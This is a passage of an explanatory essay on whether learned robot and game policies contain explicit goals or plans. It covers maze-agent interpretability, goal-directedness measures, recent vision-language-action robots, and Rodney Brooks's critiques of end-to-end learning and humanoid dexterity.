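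When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner forked, it reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. Mini and colleagues predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy from three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. They conclude that the policy pursues more than one goal, depending on the maze. Turner supervised the project, and the result fits his view of reward.

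About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these 11 channels, they replaced their contents with those from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's route mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

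The results were weaker when averaged over every square where the mouse could stand. Replacing the channels changed the probabilities of its moves by 1.26 percent when the cheese's position was random and 0.88 percent when it stayed the same. Replacing eleven randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54 and 0.60 percent. The difference is small, perhaps partly because most squares are not forks.

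### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues then edited the network by hand, setting one number in one channel to 5.5 and leaving the other 32,767 numbers at that layer unchanged. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that number and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn, and calculated how strongly the policy favored the direct route. For a route of $t$ moves, the score is

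$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at each square. In 13-by-13 mazes the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

These are averages per move, not success rates. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the route without error $0.647^{10}$, or about 1.3 percent, of the time. It could still arrive after some wrong moves. The average also combines squares that were easy to target with others that were hard.

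The method had trouble steering the mouse to squares far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have ways of tracking it that the researchers did not find. They also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner worked only when they added it. If the vectors controlled the strength of two goals, both adding and subtracting them should work.

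The edits may also have changed what the network detects rather than what it pursues. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image. A person misled about where the cheese is will go to the wrong place but still have the same goal. On this reading, the 11 channels detect the cheese, and later layers produce the tendency to go to the location the channels indicate.

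I would still count the channels as a modest example of an explicit goal representation, because they mark a place and direct the mouse there through unfamiliar mazes. But

 the mouse sometimes ignores a marked place, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so marking a place is not enough to make it the destination.

### Four tests for a goal

Psychologists face a similar problem with animals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that, unlike reflexes and habits, goals combine with knowledge about the world to guide behavior. Suppose a rat learns the way to water in a maze, and experimenters then move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little retraining, they take this as evidence of a goal. If it keeps going there, its behavior looks more like a habit.

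Together, this test and the ones for networks give four conditions. Researchers should be able to decode the goal from the policy's internal activity, and changing the goal there should change the behavior. The goal should also persist when the situation changes, and the behavior should adapt so that the policy still reaches it.

| Test | Coin agent | Maze agent | Velocity-tracking walker |
|---|---|---|---|
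| Researchers can decode the goal | Nobody has reported one | Yes, 11 channels mark the cheese | Yes, because the command is an input |
| Changing it changes behavior | Untested | Yes, but some places are hard to target | Yes, moving the joystick changes the speed |
| It persists across situations | The agent moves right on new levels, even beyond the wall | Partly, since the corner sometimes wins | Yes, until a person changes the command |
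| Behavior adapts to reach it | It gets past obstacles but does not turn back for the coin | It often finds cheese in new places | It corrects its steps after a kick but cannot plan a detour |

The walker does surprisingly well, but mostly because people supply its goal. Its entries are based on its design and on tests of the whole robot, since none of these experiments looked for a goal inside a walking network. The maze agent is more interesting because nobody gave it the cheese's position as a separate input.

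A coin agent trained with varied coin positions does better on the last test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a formal definition of intention to both kinds of agent by considering what happens when the coin is directly in front of the character. The agent trained with varied positions no longer travels to the end of the level, which suggests that it had been going there to get the coin. The original agent still goes there. A reflex to approach any nearby coin would also pass this test, so passing doesn't establish that the agent represents a goal.

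Decoding a goal from a model's activity doesn't guarantee that the model uses that information to act. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate a grid to a goal square. A probe, which is a small neural network trained to extract information from the model's activity, could recover the goal's approximate position. Replacing the activity in a single layer did not change the model's moves, but replacing it in every layer at once did, at certain points in the text. Information about the goal's position may be spread across many layers, or the probe may have found a copy that the model doesn't use.

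### Measuring goal-directedness from behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed attributing goals to a system without looking inside it. Under his intentional stance, we are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and goals when this helps us predict its behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

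The calculation starts with a candidate utility function $U$, which scores outcomes. For a single decision, it predicts the action $a$ in situation $s$ with the formula

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid b,s]}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how reliably the system chooses the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the prediction is a random choice, and a large $\beta$ predicts the best action almost every time. MEG is the improvement over random guessing at the value of $\beta$ that predicts best:

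$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(a\mid s) - \log\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of possible actions. For a series of decisions, the terms add up, and the predictions take later rewards into account.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it misses. The best prediction based on this utility function gives a move toward the cheese a probability of 0.8, for an average log probability of $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing gives $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese has the same MEG, because its behavior is just as predictable from the same utility function.

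MEG depends heavily on which outcomes the investigator considers. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so that result is uninformative. MacDermott and colleagues also note that, for an agent that follows instructions, the utility function has to include the instruction. A walking robot that follows different speed commands might seem indifferent to speed until the investigator scores how closely its speed matches the command.

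The measure also covers only the situations in which someone observes the system. On CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same behavior, so they would get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation could separate true goals from such coincidences, and that examining a network's mechanism may eventually work better than measuring its behavior.

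An agent can score low because it lacks ability or because it lacks the goal. In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure that first estimates what an agent can do, then compares its behavior with the best those abilities allow. Arghal and colleagues instead checked their language model's moves against the map they had decoded from its activity. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. If the probe recovered the map the model was using, many of the mistakes may have come from an inaccurate map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

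### Whether the goal is in the observer

Dennett's approach lets an observer call a system goal-directed whatever is inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model chosen by the investigator fits a system.

Their most persuasive argument is about how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese might be pursuing that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Looking inside the network doesn't settle this, because someone still has to decide what an internal state stands for. The 11 channels in the maze network could stand for cheese, the place to go, or a patch of yellow pixels.

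Experiments can settle some of these questions. Before Langosco and colleagues let their agent pass through the wall, "move right" and "go to the wall" described its behavior equally well, but afterward only "move right" did. Swapping the cheese for another yellow object could test what the maze channels respond to. No practical set of experiments can distinguish all possible descriptions, but this is also true of goals in animals and people.

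Brooks's claim was about whether a robot contains explicit goals, not whether it is useful to describe the robot as having them. Herbert's program contained no explicit goal, yet a measure like MEG might well give the robot a high score for bringing back soda cans. Behavioral scores therefore can't count against his claim, but redirecting a mouse by changing one number inside its network can.

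## Do the most capable learned robots of 2025 and 2026 do without explicit plans?

A person steers the T1 humanoid with a joystick. Developers now also build robots that use cameras, arms and legs to follow instructions in ordinary language, such as to put a watering can in a bin. In most of these robots, a large, slow network at the upper level interprets the instruction and the scene, and a smaller, faster one below it moves the body. The upper network usually starts as a vision-language model, which is trained on vast numbers of images and texts. Developers call the whole system a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

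Any explicit plans in these robots would most likely be in the upper level, but an upper level can pass down a goal without first comparing ways to reach it.

### One vector between two networks

The robotics company Figure introduced a two-level controller for a humanoid's upper body in 2025. According to Figure's *Helix*, the upper network, S2, has 7 billion parameters and runs 7 to 9 times a second. It receives a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and a command in words, and condenses them into one vector, a list of numbers. The lower network, S1, has 80 million parameters. It combines the latest vector with new images and sets the positions of the hands, head and torso 200 times a second. S1 therefore acts about 25 times for each S2 update, so it can respond to a slipping cup before the next vector arrives.

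Figure says the vector encodes "high-level behavioral intent", but nobody chose its contents. Both networks learned together from about 500 hours of people operating robots remotely. Training reduced the difference between S1's output and the operator's actions, and the corrections passed back through the vector into S2. This was imitation learning, not reinforcement learning, so there was no reward function.

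S1 receives the command only through the vector, so the vector must carry whatever distinguishes "pick up the ketchup" from "pick up the cookies". The vector is plausibly an explicit goal, but it could also be a description of the object to grasp, much as the maze network's channels marked the cheese. Figure reports no experiment that edits the vector to test which it is.

S1 also outputs an estimate of how much of the task is complete, which makes it easier to run one behavior after another.

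### Sixty-one actions in a kitchen

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a version of the system that also controls the legs and adds a third network, S0. S1 now sends targets for every joint to S0, which has 10 million parameters and issues motor commands 1,000 times a second. Figure trained S0 by reinforcement learning in simulation to reproduce over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. S0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Reinforcement learning therefore supplies the robot's balance and coordination, much as it does on the T1.

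In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher over four minutes without human help. It performed 61 actions in the right order, closing a drawer with its hip and lifting the dishwasher door with its foot when its hands were full. Figure doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rate, so the video shows that the robot can do this but not how often it succeeds.

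It is also unclear how the robot ordered its actions. Figure credits S2 with sequencing them, but a robot can follow a long sequence without a plan if the scene always shows what to do next. Herbert, for example, went home because it was holding a can. A dishwasher is harder, because a half-unloaded rack can look much like a half-loaded one, and a robot that reacted only to the current image might put the dirty dishes away. Figure says the robot keeps track of the task for minutes at a time but does not explain where the robot stores this information. The robot may also have learned the order for one kitchen. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Helix 02 depended on data from the places where it would later work.

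Figure tested the next version, Helix 2.5, in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that had supplied no training data. For each chore, the company compared a policy first trained on Index, its collection of data on human behavior, with one that started from random weights, keeping everything else the same. The counts come from PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5* (2026), a Korean summary of Figure's results.

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
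|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels and putting them in a basket | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 |
| Putting 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 |

An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore without a person stepping in, which is a demanding test. If the robot's chances with each toy were independent, a 40 percent success rate with 14 toys would mean it handled each toy successfully about 94 percent of the time. But the figures come from the company, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently reviewed them.

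The comparison changed only the pretraining, so it can't show whether an upper level helped. The chores may not need much of one. The robot can see from the toys still on the floor how much tidying is left, and it didn't have to work out which chore to do because each chore had its own version of the network. Helix 2.5 also learned from Index alone, whereas Helix 02 had started from a vision-language model.

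### Written steps at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in 2025, produces explicit plans in words. An embodied reasoning (ER) model breaks a task into steps, and an action model carries them out. The action model can also write text before the robot moves. In Google's example of sorting laundry by color, it first determines that white clothes go in one bin and the rest in another. It then writes a step such as putting the red sweater in the black bin, followed by a smaller one such as moving the sweater closer.

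The 2026 version keeps this division. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, the ER model plans multi-step tasks, can use tools such as Google Search, and hands movement to the action model. It plans the next step while the robot is still doing the current one. The same article reports Google's own success rates for an Apollo humanoid, which were 92 percent for unscrewing a light bulb, 36 percent for screwing one in, and 44 percent for closing a trash bag. These are single, short tasks that need little planning, so most of the failures probably occurred in the movement.

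When single steps fail this often, an upper level is useful for detecting failures and retrying, even if it never compares plans. The ER model is only moderately good at this. It correctly identified when an action should end 91.3 percent of the time, but placed a task's progress in the right fifth (0 to 20 percent complete, 20 to 40, and so on) only 57.4 percent of the time.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer action model in November 2026. Google reports that Apollo robots using it succeeded 96 percent of the time in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines. The robots moved parts from bins to trays in the order the cars needed them, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*. The ER model kept track of the workflow. The trial shows impressive manipulation but is weak evidence of planning, because the production line had already fixed the order.

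UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* points out that the models run on cloud servers, which adds a delay. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said it would be difficult to eliminate the remaining 4 percent of failures.

### Naming the next subtask

Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, put both levels in one network. Its π0.5 model (2025) receives an overall instruction such as "clean the kitchen", names the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates one second of movement as 50 successive commands. In symbols,

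$$\pi(a,\hat\ell \mid o,\ell) = \pi(\hat\ell \mid o,\ell)\;\pi(a \mid o,\hat\ell)$$

where $o$ is what the robot currently senses, $\ell$ the overall instruction, $\hat\ell$ the subtask and $a$ the movement. The last factor does not contain $\ell$. The part that generates movement receives "pick up the plate" but not "clean the kitchen", so the subtask really does steer the robot.

The subtask is therefore an explicit goal, but it isn't a plan. The network outputs one subtask at a time, and its design doesn't require it to predict and compare the results of several.

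The model could do household tasks in homes it had never encountered, though Physical Intelligence calls it "far from perfect" and says it doesn't always succeed on the first attempt. The company's researchers also describe it opening and closing a drawer several times while putting things away. This looks more like a robot choosing each subtask from the current scene than one working through a stored sequence.

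### Removing the words

The same researchers tested whether naming subtasks matters. The full model did best, beating even a version that got its subtasks from a person. More surprisingly, the second-best version had learned to predict subtasks during training but didn't use them when it ran; the overall instruction went straight to the part that generates movement. A version that had never learned to predict subtasks did much worse.

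Stating the subtask therefore helped, but much of the benefit came from having learned to predict it. Perhaps the network still works out the subtask without putting it into words. It may instead have learned which features of a kitchen matter, such as a plate that isn't in the sink, and to react to them directly. Brooks would welcome the second explanation. Researchers could test the first with the methods they used on the Sokoban network, by looking for upcoming subtasks in the network's internal activity and changing them.

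Google ran a similar comparison on Gemini Robotics 1.5. The robots got further on multi-step tasks with the action model's written thinking switched on than off. This is evidence that the content of the text helps, but writing it also gives the network more computation before it acts. A control with irrelevant text of the same length would help separate these two effects.

University researchers have found the same pattern in smaller models. In 2024 a group that included Berkeley and Stanford researchers trained a robot arm's model to write out a plan, the current step and the positions of objects before each movement. This raised its success rate on difficult new tasks by 28 percentage points. People could also correct the robot's movements by editing what it had written. In follow-up work in 2025, models trained on such text did better than models trained without it, even when they didn't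 write it out in full while acting. They also ran about three times as fast as models that did write it out in full.

No independent test isolates the effect of the written steps in the commercial systems. In 2025 seven academic institutions ran RoboArena, which made over 600 blind head-to-head comparisons of general-purpose policies, including several from Physical Intelligence. It compared whole policies, so it can't show what the written steps contribute. Epoch AI, a research institute, concluded in a broader review that general-purpose models still need additional training on harder tasks and aren't reliable enough at them for wide commercial use. The tasks robots already do commercially, such as picking items in warehouses, are simpler, and purpose-built systems handle them well.

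### Asking for better than average

Physical Intelligence later added reinforcement learning in a model named π*0.6. A second network learned to predict how many more steps an attempt would take, with a large penalty for failure. Training used these predictions to label each action as better or worse than expected. The policy then learned from all the actions, with the label as an input. On the robot, engineers set the label to "positive" so that the policy would choose the kind of action that had turned out better than expected.

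The company reports that this more than doubled the rate of work on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

This robot is another in-between case on whether reward is used only in training. The network that predicts remaining steps doesn't run on the robot, but the policy's input still includes a trace of the reward, the word "positive". Unlike MuZero, the policy doesn't use reward to score its options. But if an engineer changed the label to "negative", the robot should start to move like its own worse attempts without any retraining.

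### Soccer with and without a selector

Labiosa and colleagues' RoboCup robots relied on hand-written rules to switch between learned policies. The final system built by Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also published in 2024, had no component for selecting between policies.

Their humanoids were about 51 centimeters tall and played one-on-one. The team first trained one policy to get up from the ground and another to score goals. They then trained a single network to play whole matches against earlier versions of itself. At first, they penalized the network for departing from the getting-up policy when the robot was on the ground and from the scoring policy when it was upright. These penalties faded as the network improved, so it could find better ways to play.

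Controlled by the finished network, the robot moved smoothly from falling to standing to kicking. It walked 181 percent faster and took 63 percent less time to get up than it did with a hand-scripted controller. It also learned to step into the path of an opponent's shot. The program had no explicit subtasks or plans. However, external cameras supplied the positions of the ball and both players, so the robot did not have to do much of the perception that Brooks considered essential.

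DeepMind's merged network found transitions that the RoboCup team had to specify by hand. Both teams' robots are very different from household robots, because the aim of soccer never changes. Household robots may have an upper level mainly because people want to give them different instructions. That is a reason to represent goals, but not necessarily to compare plans.

### Closer to the hybrids of the 1990s

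Figure criticizes conventional robots because their separate controllers make them "walk, stop, stabilize, reach, grasp, walk again". The same criticism would apply to Brooks's robots. Herbert's arm, for example, began to search only when its wheels stopped. Figure divides control by speed instead of by activity, so S1 handles walking and grasping together.

This division is closer to the design of the hybrid robots that followed subsumption than to subsumption itself. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* describes how several groups arrived at much the same design around 1990. A controller at the bottom ran fast feedback loops with little or no memory, a sequencer in the middle chose which loops to run and remembered what had happened so far, and a deliberator at the top did slow work such as planning. Gat thought subsumption had reached the limit of its capabilities, partly because its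 upper layers interfered with the internal workings of the lower ones, so engineers couldn't design the layers independently. Even Jonathan Connell, who had programmed Herbert, later built a robot at IBM with a symbolic layer above a subsumption layer.

| System | What the upper level sends down | What the lower level does |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | A heading that replaces the one from the wandering layer | Avoids obstacles, with or without a heading |
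| 1990s hybrids | Symbolic steps, which the sequencer turns into a choice of feedback loops | Runs the chosen loops |
| Helix 02 | A learned vector from S2, then joint targets from S1 | Balances and moves to match the targets |
| Gemini Robotics | Steps in words | Turns each step into movement |
| π0.5 | A subtask in words, within one network | Generates a second of movement |

Allen's headings show that subsumption could pass something like an instruction downward. But Allen's lower layers had activities of their own, so if an engineer disconnected the exploring layer, the robot went on wandering and avoiding people. In the first Helix, if S2 stopped, S1 would keep acting on the last vector it had received and would have no other information about what to do.

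The newer robots also differ from the 1990s hybrids, whose layers exchanged symbols written by engineers. Training determined the contents of the vector that Helix passes between its layers. Where the upper level passes words instead, they are easier to read than a vector, but training still determines how the lower level responds to them. None of the three developers describes an equivalent of Shakey's stored description of the rooms. The first Helix and π0.5 repeatedly use new camera images to decide what to do, which is close to using the world as its own model.

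The repeated opening of a drawer fits Brooks's prediction that hybrid robots would inherit their planners' limitations, but the failures to screw in a light bulb don't fit it, because the hand couldn't carry out a clear instruction.

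## What does Brooks himself say about end-to-end learning?

Brooks accepts that learning works, but he has not claimed trained policies as proof that he was right. In his September 2025 slides, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (Brooks, 2025), he listed deep learning models among the reasons this is a golden age for putting robots to work. But he thinks enthusiasts overlook how much human design the successes required, and he expects the current way of training humanoids to fail at tasks that need skilled hands.

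### The bitter lesson and a better one

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published the essay *The Bitter Lesson* in March 2019. Drawing on the previous 70 years of AI research, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Many chess researchers had tried to encode an understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building in their own ideas about space and objects, and build in only methods that can discover such things.

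This sounds a little like Brooks in the 1980s, who also opposed giving robots hand-written descriptions of their surroundings. But six days later, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people were still supplying the knowledge, only in a different place. His main example was the convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, so if it learns to recognize a cat in one corner, it can recognize one anywhere. People designed this feature, and Brooks thought a network that had to learn it would need vastly more computation. Sutton acknowledges in his essay that modern vision networks have convolution built in, but treats this as a minor exception.

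Brooks also described a network that classified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red. Engineers could collect and label more images until the network learned about color, but Brooks considered this just another way of building in knowledge. He called it "sleight of hand" not to count this work. He wanted to compare methods by their total cost, including electricity. In 2019 a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses about 20.

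The two arguments are partly compatible, because Sutton asked which methods improve most as computing gets cheaper, while Brooks asked how much human work a method still needs. Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, weakened Brooks's main example. They drop most of the structure of convolution and still perform as well when trained on enough images. His broader point fits walking robots well, since their engineers no longer write the gait but still tune rewards and choose terrain. Brooks's reply did not mention reward functions, however.

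### Engineering before the learning starts

Brooks returned to the argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025). He imagines humanoid developers reasoning that because end-to-end learning transformed speech recognition, image labeling and language, it should produce dexterity too, given enough data about human hands. He replies that in all three cases people had designed a way to prepare the data before the main learning began.

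Speech software typically cuts sound into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and measures the strength of different frequency bands in each frame. These techniques draw on telephone engineers' research into which parts of a signal a listener needs. Image software arranges the camera's stream of numbers into a grid and often feeds it to convolutional layers. Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version of these layers on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. A language model receives text in pieces called tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers (12,288 numbers per token in GPT-3).

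Language is the weakest of the three examples. An algorithm chooses the tokens from statistics, and training usually sets the numbers that represent them along with the network's other weights, so people supply a format more than knowledge. Brooks is more persuasive when he points out that people had long been able to record speech, images and writing for others to understand in another place and time, but have no comparable way to record and replay what a hand feels. Developers who want to train a robot on touch therefore have to work out what to record first.

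### What a video of a hand leaves out

Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University to show how much people rely on touch. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some of these receptors detect the vibrations of an object starting to slip, while other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force.

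A simple calculation shows why a video can't replace these signals. To hold a cup of mass $m$ between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least

$$F = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $\mu$ is the friction between finger and cup. For a 300-gram cup and a friction coefficient of 0.5, this is about 2.9 newtons. If the cup is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.25, it is 5.9 newtons, yet the two grips may look identical on video. A person feels the cup start to slip and squeezes harder.

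Figure and Tesla had both announced plans to train humanoids on videos of people at work, and Brooks understood them to mean that video would be enough. He disagrees, and he doesn't think that having people operate the robots remotely solves the problem either. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates that remote operation is precise only to within 1 to 3 centimeters and notes that the operator gets no sense of touch and little control over individual fingers. Folding a towel doesn't require finer precision, touch or control over individual fingers, so success with towels is weak evidence that a robot can do other tasks.

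Brooks is more hopeful about academic work. One example is a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person's hand drives a robot hand mounted about 10 centimeters away. The robot hand's touch sensors record each contact, while the person feels forces at the finger joints. Brooks calls this a step beyond visual data but says it is still far from capturing everything a person feels.

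### A plan for the fingers

Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, he writes, a policy maps current sensor readings to an immediate action. He suspects that people sometimes follow a "dexterity plan" and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. Someone lighting a match might plan to pinch it, turn it and strike it. If it slipped, they could grip harder without changing the plan. Brooks suggests that a finite state machine might represent such a plan. A robot would then have to learn how to plan its subtasks and how touch should modify them.

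This is the closest Brooks comes in these essays to discussing plans inside learned policies. He does not say whether a network could develop a plan without being designed to, as the Sokoban network did, or whether trained networks contain explicit goals. He also describes only the simplest kind of policy. Others have a memory of earlier readings, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 outputs the name of a subtask before it moves.

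His suggestion is very different from his 1987 description of robots with no choices to make. It fits better with his 1991 position, which accepted plans that were not central or symbolic. Finite state machines were also the building blocks of his subsumption robots.

Brooks has said a little more about world models in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). He thinks it is probably reasonable to want robots to have them, but complains that everybody means something different by the term. He calls it "wacky" to spend millions training a network to extract a world model from a video game, because the game's code already contains one.

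### Eight times the weight

Brooks objects to walking humanoids because they are dangerous when they fall. He believes most of them balance using the zero-moment point, a method that calculates where the ground's support has to act to keep the robot from tipping and keeps that point under the feet. He thinks companies have added reinforcement learning on top of this method, but admits they say little about what they do. His description doesn't fit the T1 humanoid, whose policy turns sensor readings directly into joint targets.

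The danger doesn't depend on the balancing method, however. A stumbling robot drives its legs hard to recover, and if it falls anyway, those heavy metal legs are already moving fast. Cutting the power does not stop them. Small humanoids seem safe, but a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs $2^3 = 8$ times as much. Brooks concludes that it needs at least eight times the energy. The energy of a simple fall grows even faster, because the robot's center of mass also starts twice as high:

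$$E = mgh \propto s^3 \times s = s^4$$

Doubling the scale $s$ therefore multiplies this energy by 16. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 meters from a full-size humanoid while it walks.

Brooks had described humanoids as very stiff. A commenter who wrote as one of the makers of Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, replied that earlier versions of Digit had fiberglass springs and that its motors can now imitate springs. The commenter also said that 24 months was a conservative estimate for a robot that could work safely next to people in industry. Brooks told the commenter not to hold their breath. Better motor control answers his point about stiffness, but not the one about the weight of a falling robot.

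### Hands that manage without touch

The most informed objection to the match videos came from a manipulation researcher who signed his comment "Oliver". He was struck that the woman, who had relied on touch all her life, found another way to light the match in about 20 seconds, and he expected practice to make her nearly as good as before. His own group had built soft robot hands that handle objects robustly without sensors because the material yields to the object's shape. He still agreed with Brooks that dexterity will ultimately need sensing, and with his overall argument about humanoids.

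Another reader pointed out that skeptics had also expected language models to fail because the models had no experience of the things words refer to. This is a good objection, since Brooks admits that the models' success surprised him. But the same reader added that nobody has a collection of dexterity data comparable to the text on the internet. A third reader suggested replacing touch with other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks answered that he did not object to this and was only arguing that ordinary cameras would not be enough.

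Some results suggest that robots can do more without touch than Brooks's argument implies. In 2018, OpenAI's robot hand turned a block in its palm without using touch sensors. Brooks also cited, as a challenge to the industry, Holson's proposed Olympics for humanoids, which has fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had learned several of these tasks, including using a key and washing a greasy pan, with cameras and simple two-fingered grippers. But the company trained its model further on each task, and Brooks complains that robot hands do well at one task and then fail to generalize.

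Figure moved toward Brooks's position on touch. About two weeks after his essay, it announced a new humanoid with touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms. In January 2026, it showed the robot picking up single pills and pushing a measured dose out of a syringe. These demonstrations don't show how often the robot succeeds or how much the touch sensors contributed. A comparison with the sensors switched off would help measure their contribution.

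Other recent evidence is mixed. DeGeurin's *Severed robot hand looks like a futuristic Thing from ‘The Addams Family’* (2026) reports that a detached robot hand can type and play a video game. Pressing keys is much easier than finding an object by feel, however. An Apollo humanoid running Google DeepMind's models usually failed to screw in a light bulb. Delicate laboratory work also remains largely manual. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) describes a graduate student who has implanted lenses in mouse brains hundreds of times and struggles to explain how she does it.

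### Predictions through 2036

In January 2026 Brooks predicted that robot hands in practical use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. This will be hard to score, because he also thinks they may improve markedly and still be pathetic. His 2018 prediction is easier to test. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030, and hoped they would by 2040. He left these dates unchanged in July 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

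In the scorecard, Brooks is confident, at least for the next ten years, that developers are collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing. But he concedes that he may be mistaken in a third argument, that learning might not be the right approach at all. Success with a different kind of learning, using touch and some form of plan, would therefore not contradict his main position.

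In August 2026 Brooks gave a general reason for his caution in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration, and that widespread use takes much longer. His examples, which include neural networks and self-driving cars, show that progress can be slow, but he chose them himself, and we can't judge from them how far along robot hands already are.

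Brooks also has a commercial interest in the outcome. He is chief technology officer of Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked why it doesn't build humanoids instead. Heater's *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots*, an interview on the company's website, reports that he now dismisses many pilot projects as "humanoid deployment theater". The companies he criticizes have at least as strong an interest in the opposite conclusion.

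### Bodies, then and now

Brooks connects his current criticism to a distinction he made in 1991. A robot is situated if the world around it directly influences its behavior, and embodied if it has a body whose actions immediately affect what it senses. He says current training for both walking and dexterity ignores embodiment or tries to cancel it out, in a sentence he calls the most important in the scorecard. He describes the result as "just apps with legs and arms".

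This criticism applies more to a robot hand trained on video than to a learned walking policy. Training for walking usually includes a simulated body with mass, friction and limited motor strength, and Fu and colleagues' robot found its gaits because some movements took less energy. Randomizing the body's properties teaches a policy to depend less on their exact values, but the policy still has to control forces and inertia, even if it does so in a simulator first.

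Brooks also wrote that humanoids dance without any real-time sensing. Taken literally, this is wrong for the policies described earlier, which take readings from the joints and an inertial sensor many times a second. But he is right that a robot dancing this way may have no information about the room around it.

Brooks's favorite counterexample to the humanoid hand is the suction gripper. Its soft cup bends to fit a package, so the control program doesn't have to calculate the shape of the contact. He thinks engineers might be able to train such a gripper with visual data alone, because the material and the suction handle the contact. This approach continues his early interest in simple machines that rely on their bodies and surroundings, and it still depends on careful engineering.

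Brooks also chooses which ideas to challenge in much the same way as before. He said in a 1997 film that he looks for an assumption everybody shares and then negates it (Fernholz, *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*). In the 1980s he rejected the assumption that a robot needs a central world model, and now he rejects the assumption that enough data can replace an understanding of touch.

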